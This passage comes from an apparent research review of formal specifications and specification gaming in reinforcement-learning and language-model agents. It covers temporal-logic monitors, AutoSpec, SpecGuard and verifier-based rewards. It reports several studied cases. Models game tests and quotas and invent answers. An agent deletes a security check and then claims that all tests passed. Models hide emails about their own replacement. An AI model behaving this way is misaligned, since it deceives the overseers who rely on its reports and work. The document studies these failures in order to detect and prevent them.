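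Without shaping, the formula made no difference in the two larger grids. Agents with the task reward found no satisfying policy in up to a million episodes, and agents with the sparse acceptance reward found none in up to two million. With shaping, every run succeeded within 3,000 episodes. This is strong evidence that shaping derived from a formula helps agents learn, but it isn't evidence about gaming, which is a different problem from failing to learn.

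Elsewhere, the choice of reward did not affect how the agents treated the clause. In a taxi task with a maintenance rule, every policy avoided the situation where the rule applies. In one office task, every agent could go around the decorations without any disadvantage. In another, agents could fetch coffee and mail in either order, and the order varied from run to run regardless of the reward. In a simulated water tank, the dynamics forced the controller to switch modes, so the policies trained with both formula-based rewards triggered the switching rules.

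These results are weak evidence on whether formal specifications reduce gaming in practice. The formulas for the three safety gridworlds mention the button, the punishment and the whisky, which Leike and colleagues had already described as hazards. Even with the hazard known, one formula was incomplete. Leike and colleagues want the agent in Absent Supervisor to take the long path in every episode, but Bacchiani's formula restricts only the episodes without a supervisor. An agent trained on it could cross the forbidden tile when the supervisor is present and still satisfy the formula.

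The environments are also small enough for exact computation. Bacchiani acknowledges that deep reinforcement learning would require estimating vacuity from samples and comparing policies approximately. The finding that sparse rewards favour avoidance comes from FrozenLake alone.

### Refining a specification automatically

An omission might be easier to deal with if a program could repair the formula. In a thesis abstract that shares its title with Bansal's text, Ambadkar (2026) names coarse or under-specified formulas as a practical limit of the approach and proposes automatic refinement. The method, AutoSpec, appears in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, by Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma. It works on the subgoal graph of a SPECTRL program. When the policy for an edge succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec samples runs and tries four changes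 in order:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and adds places where runs failed to the region to avoid.
2. It inserts a waypoint, based on the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It separates the starting points that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps only the former.
4. It looks for another route to the target through existing subgoals.

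In a grid of nine rooms where the target region included a blocked room, the first change raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated grids of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%, while computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec needs successful runs to learn from, so it could not refine the later edges when the learning algorithm spread its exploration too thinly to produce successful runs there.

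Every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original. This protects the stated requirements, but it also makes the original formula the standard of success. If an agent reliably exploits the formula, its success rate is high and AutoSpec changes nothing. If an exploit works only some of the time, the exploiting runs count as successes, and AutoSpec may shrink the target region around them. In the office with the mislabelled fire extinguisher, for example, refinement could narrow "coffee" to the area around the extinguisher. AutoSpec can add a missing constraint, such as avoiding a passage where the agent often fails, only if its absence causes failures under the original formula.

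### The missing comparison

Testing whether formal specifications reduce gaming would require comparing people who write formulas with people who write rewards for the same task, when neither group knows how the task can be gamed. No such study appears to exist. Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with hand-written rewards, but they measured task completion and wrote the formulas themselves.

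The closest evidence is a user study by Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025). *Goals vs. Rewards* asked people without expertise in AI to specify a desired behaviour as either a goal (a partial description of the final state) or a reward function. Participants strongly preferred goals, but they were about equally good at specifying behaviour in either form and at predicting what behaviour a given goal or reward would produce.

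Rani and colleagues call a specification under-specified if its optimal solutions include behaviour other than the target, and they link this to specification gaming. But their task goals describe only where the agent should end up, so the study does not test temporal formulas. Participants also saw the task in a simple interface with no hidden exploit for an optimiser to find.

A more direct experiment could use an environment like the cleaning gridworld, with the rug listed among the robot's tools but no hint that it can fool the sensor. One group would write a formula and the other a reward function, with the same time and propositions. The researchers would then train agents on every submission and count how many hide the dirt. To test whether formulas reduce mistakes or make them easier to notice, they would also have to let both groups revise their work after seeing an agent's behaviour,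 and compare the counts before and after.

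## Formal specifications for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to search, open web pages, edit files or run commands. The program that runs the agent can record every call, and this record can serve as the trace. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step as the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the step's position in the run. An atomic proposition is then a statement about one call, such as "the agent called the search tool with this query" or "the agent submitted the payment form". Formulas in *AgentLTL* can also range over values in the record, so one rule can require the agent to write back every file it reads.

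Labels are easier to get right here than with a camera, because the program knows exactly which calls it carried out. But a call does not always show its effect. An agent can change a file with an editing tool or with a shell command, and a labelling function that recognises only the editing tool misses changes made through the shell. Agent-C, the monitor in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), records the state of the tools as well as their inputs and outputs, so its rules can refer to the data the agent reads or changes. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether existing records hold enough detail to check multi-step safety rules, using sources such as the 36,700 runs published with the security benchmark AgentDojo.

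### One task with three kinds of requirement

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to fix a bug in the Python plotting library Matplotlib, run the tests before committing, and write a helpful summary. The bug is a real one in which the library computed the axis limits for some histograms from a simplified set of points, so part of the plot fell outside the axes.

Running the tests before committing is an event-based requirement, and temporal logic can state it. The obvious formula is ¬commit U pass, where "pass" means a test run without failures. But an agent can satisfy this by running the tests, editing the code again and committing the untested version. A stricter formula covers every edit:

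G(edit → ((¬commit U pass) ∨ G ¬commit))

A formal specification can require that, after each edit, the agent not commit until the tests pass, while allowing it never to commit. This specification still permits the agent to delete a failing test, so the designer also has to protect the test files.

The limits that the repaired code computes are an output-based requirement. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a spectrum of ways to state such requirements:

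- A test gives one input and the expected output. For the points (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 1), the limits must be 0 to 2 horizontally and 0 to 3 vertically.
- A contract is a condition that the program checks whenever it runs, such as "every point lies within the limits".
- A logical contract states a condition that a verifier proves for all possible inputs.

Lahiri's spectrum ends with specialised languages in which the specification is complete enough for a program to generate the code from it.

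Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, give a logical contract for this bug. Every point must lie inside the box, and each of the four sides must touch at least one point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would satisfy the contract. They prove a repaired version correct in Lean, a language whose compiler checks proofs. But the proof covers a Lean model of the fix, and it assumes that one Matplotlib function returns all the points unchanged. No proof connects the model to the Python code, so they test the two against each other on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

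"A helpful summary" has no accepted formal definition, so a program can check only substitutes for it. For example, a rule by Elkoussy and Perez requires every identifier, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. This excludes invented function names, but an accurate and useless summary passes, as does a refusal that contains no identifiers, paths or numbers. When they told models to answer questions about code only from retrieved evidence, more answers met the rule, but most of the additional ones were refusals.

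### How often agents exploit their objectives

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings to measure specification gaming. Two of them use the same coding task at different difficulties. The last column of the table suggests how a designer might exclude each exploit:

| Setting | What counts as gaming | A possible formal rule |
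|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link from hostile customers | Every conversation ends with the link |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty | No answer to an empty file |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota | Every recorded sale meets the listed conditions |
| Coding, easy and hard | Writing code that passes an incorrect test | A specification written independently of the tests |
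| Multiple choice with a known score | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader favours | An answer key |
| Multiple choice between actions | Choosing a misaligned action with a high reward | None, unless someone defines "misaligned" |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email about a replacement for itself more often than one about a replacement for another assistant | None over a single run |

Ordinary temporal logic cannot express the gaming in the email setting, because ignoring one email may be reasonable and the gaming appears only when one compares runs. Elkoussy and Perez note that their logic cannot express such properties, known as hyperproperties. Writing the other rules is easy only for someone who already knows the exploit.

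Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are now more than a year old.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning by comparing four pairs of open models, the second in each pair trained from the first. The second model's rate of gaming was higher in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Part of the rise reflects ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The reinforcement learning in all four pairs used mathematics and coding problems with rewards that a program can check, so an exactly defined reward evidently does not prevent gaming elsewhere.

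Increasing reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Prompts helped more. When models were told to skip tasks they could not solve, the gaming rate in the data-entry setting fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for the rest. Forbidding the specific exploit reduced gaming for all but one model, though a designer can rarely name every exploit in advance.

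### Rewards computed from the record

A specification over tool calls can be used to block a call or to compute a reward. Elkoussy and Perez assign a weight to each temporal rule and define compliance as the weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight. An agent that breaks only a rule of weight 1, out of a total of 4, has a compliance of 0.75. They used this score to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 300 tasks with simple arithmetic tools. On task patterns held out of training, average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. Compliance made up only half of the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference run, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the temporal rules.

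A model can answer more tasks correctly than another but comply less. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly with a compliance of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B answered 43% correctly with a compliance of 0.87. Blocking forbidden calls with a warning, but letting the agent insist, raised compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations gave the lowest compliance for four of the seven, because the agents could no longer recover.

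Ordinary code can also express such rewards, without a formal logic. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains agents to use business software in an environment of a few hundred lines of Python, with a reward that checks the arguments and order of their calls. A logical formula, however, is easier to reuse for monitoring and to compare with the stated rule.

Most evidence that temporal logic helps with long tasks still comes from robots and simulated agents. In *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, Shah (2026) rewards each run for partial progress along the accepting path of an automaton that earns it the most, and allows the agent to reduce costs only among policies that satisfy the formula with maximum probability. In another chapter, a vision-language model plans for a robot arm and learns from failed attempts, but its plans and feedback are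 in English rather than logic. Shah proposes that future models use logic as a tool for writing and checking their own plans, but doubts that full formal guarantees for learned physical behaviour will ever be possible.

### Finding a broken task before an agent runs

Some coding tasks encourage cheating because their tests contradict their descriptions. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent that faced a corrupted test on a login system. The agent deleted a security measure that the task had asked it to keep, then reported that all tests passed. The paper reports an 81% cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues.

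SpecGuard looks for the contradiction in advance. One language-model agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a Lean function. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks a proof that no implementation f satisfies both:

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

In the Matplotlib example, the specification might give a vertical limit of 3 for some set of points while a corrupted test requires 2. No function can return both for the same points. Proofs like this take only a calculation, so the hard part is the translations.

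Biyani and Dvijotham deliberately corrupted the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks. The table compares SpecGuard, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with a majority vote of five direct judgements by the same model:

| Result | SpecGuard | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted task: conflict found | 57.0% (51.1% with a proof) | 60.2% |
| Corrupted task: no conclusion | 34.9% | 0% |
| Corrupted task: conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
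| Sound task: false alarm | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts. Its main advantage over direct judgement is that it rarely labels a broken task as sound. A cautious user could also hold back every task on which SpecGuard reaches no conclusion, which would stop about 92% of the corrupted tasks but also about 24% of the sound ones.

A proof establishes only that the two translations conflict. In a manual check of 60 certified cases, 52 were faithful to the task, two were weak and six were spurious. SpecGuard also found nine of 22 naturally occurring conflicts from GitHub, proving eight of them, and reached no conclusion on 12.

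The method assumes that the description is right. It also cannot detect tests that are too weak, because an implementation can satisfy the intent and still pass them. Weak tests are common. Ma, Mikek and colleagues found that about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed.

### Training with a verifier

A verifier can replace tests as the source of reward. *SpecRL* trains a model to write specifications for finished programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. It gives trivial specifications no reward and grades the others by how many wrong results they reject. For example, if a program finds the largest element of a list, the correct result for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] is 5. The researchers prepared the wrong results 14, 100 and 3 for this list, and one wrong result for the empty list. A specification that requires the result to be at least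 as large as every element of a non-empty list rejects only the 3, one of the four cases. A specification that also requires the result to be in the list rejects three of the four.

A specification that passes verification earns 0.5 plus half the fraction of wrong results it rejects, so rejecting a quarter of them earns 0.625 and rejecting three quarters earns 0.875. On a benchmark of longer programs, training raised the share that a seven-billion-parameter model could verify within eight attempts from 11.2% to 16.8%. The share of wrong results rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. The reward measures how accurately the specification describes the program, not how well it captures what the program's author wanted. For Matplotlib code that wrongly cuts off plots, the highest-scoring specification would describe plots that are cut off.

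In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead fix the specification and train the model to write the program and its proof. A verifier splits the proof into obligations, such as "this loop never reads past the end of the array". The reward is the weighted share of obligations the model proves, plus 2 for a complete proof. The model loses 1 if it alters the specification and 3 if it assumes something it should prove. Without penalties, a complete proof earns 3 and a partial one earns between 0 and 1. A proof that depends on a forbidden assumption earns at most −2.

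Training with this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on new Dafny programs from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a reward given only for complete proofs. On held-out SWE-Proof tasks, the rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best version of each model by its score on the same held-out tasks. When the model also had to repair the real repository, it produced verified programs for 88.1% of tasks, but its patches passed the project's tests on only 72.5%, up from 59.6% before training, because a correct proof about a model of the code does not guarantee a correct patch.

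*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar reward for proofs in Lean and lists weak specifications as a way to game the verifier.

### Who checks the specification

One view is that models can now write specifications and proofs at scale, so the effort formal methods require no longer limits their use. Ma, Mikek and colleagues used a largely automatic process to produce specifications and proofs for all 500 issues in a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. On 187 competition-style problems, Biyani and Dvijotham proved 180 model-written specifications equivalent to human-written ones. Lahiri reports that model-written conditions caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection of Java projects.

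The opposing view is that someone must still state the intent and check that the specification matches it. Lahiri, who also expects models to write most specifications, argues that only the user can say whether one is correct. For example, "Remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]" could mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and a program can be proved correct under either reading. Expert review is not a reliable safeguard. Reviewers rated one model-written specification for "common elements of two lists" as strong, although a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

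The most direct test so far supports the second position for real software. Ma, Mikek and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification for each issue, and the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and most of those that failed left part of the required behaviour unspecified. The process that produced the 500 correct specifications had access to the correct patch and the tests, which the model did not.

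Repeating this experiment with newer models could help decide between the positions. If specifications written from the request alone raised resolution as much as the correct ones, people would have much less to check. About a quarter of the patches that pass the existing tests are flawed, so the people who made the requests should also judge the programs that satisfy each specification, especially after a model has trained against it and had time to find its gaps.

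Human effort matters too. Lahiri describes a small study of 15 professional developers in which a system asked them to approve or reject a few tests on which candidate programs disagreed. The share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. A larger study could compare this method with reading the specification or the code, on tasks as complex as the Matplotlib repair. If a few such questions exposed most wrong specifications, people would still have to state their intent, but they could do so for far more software than they can review line by line.
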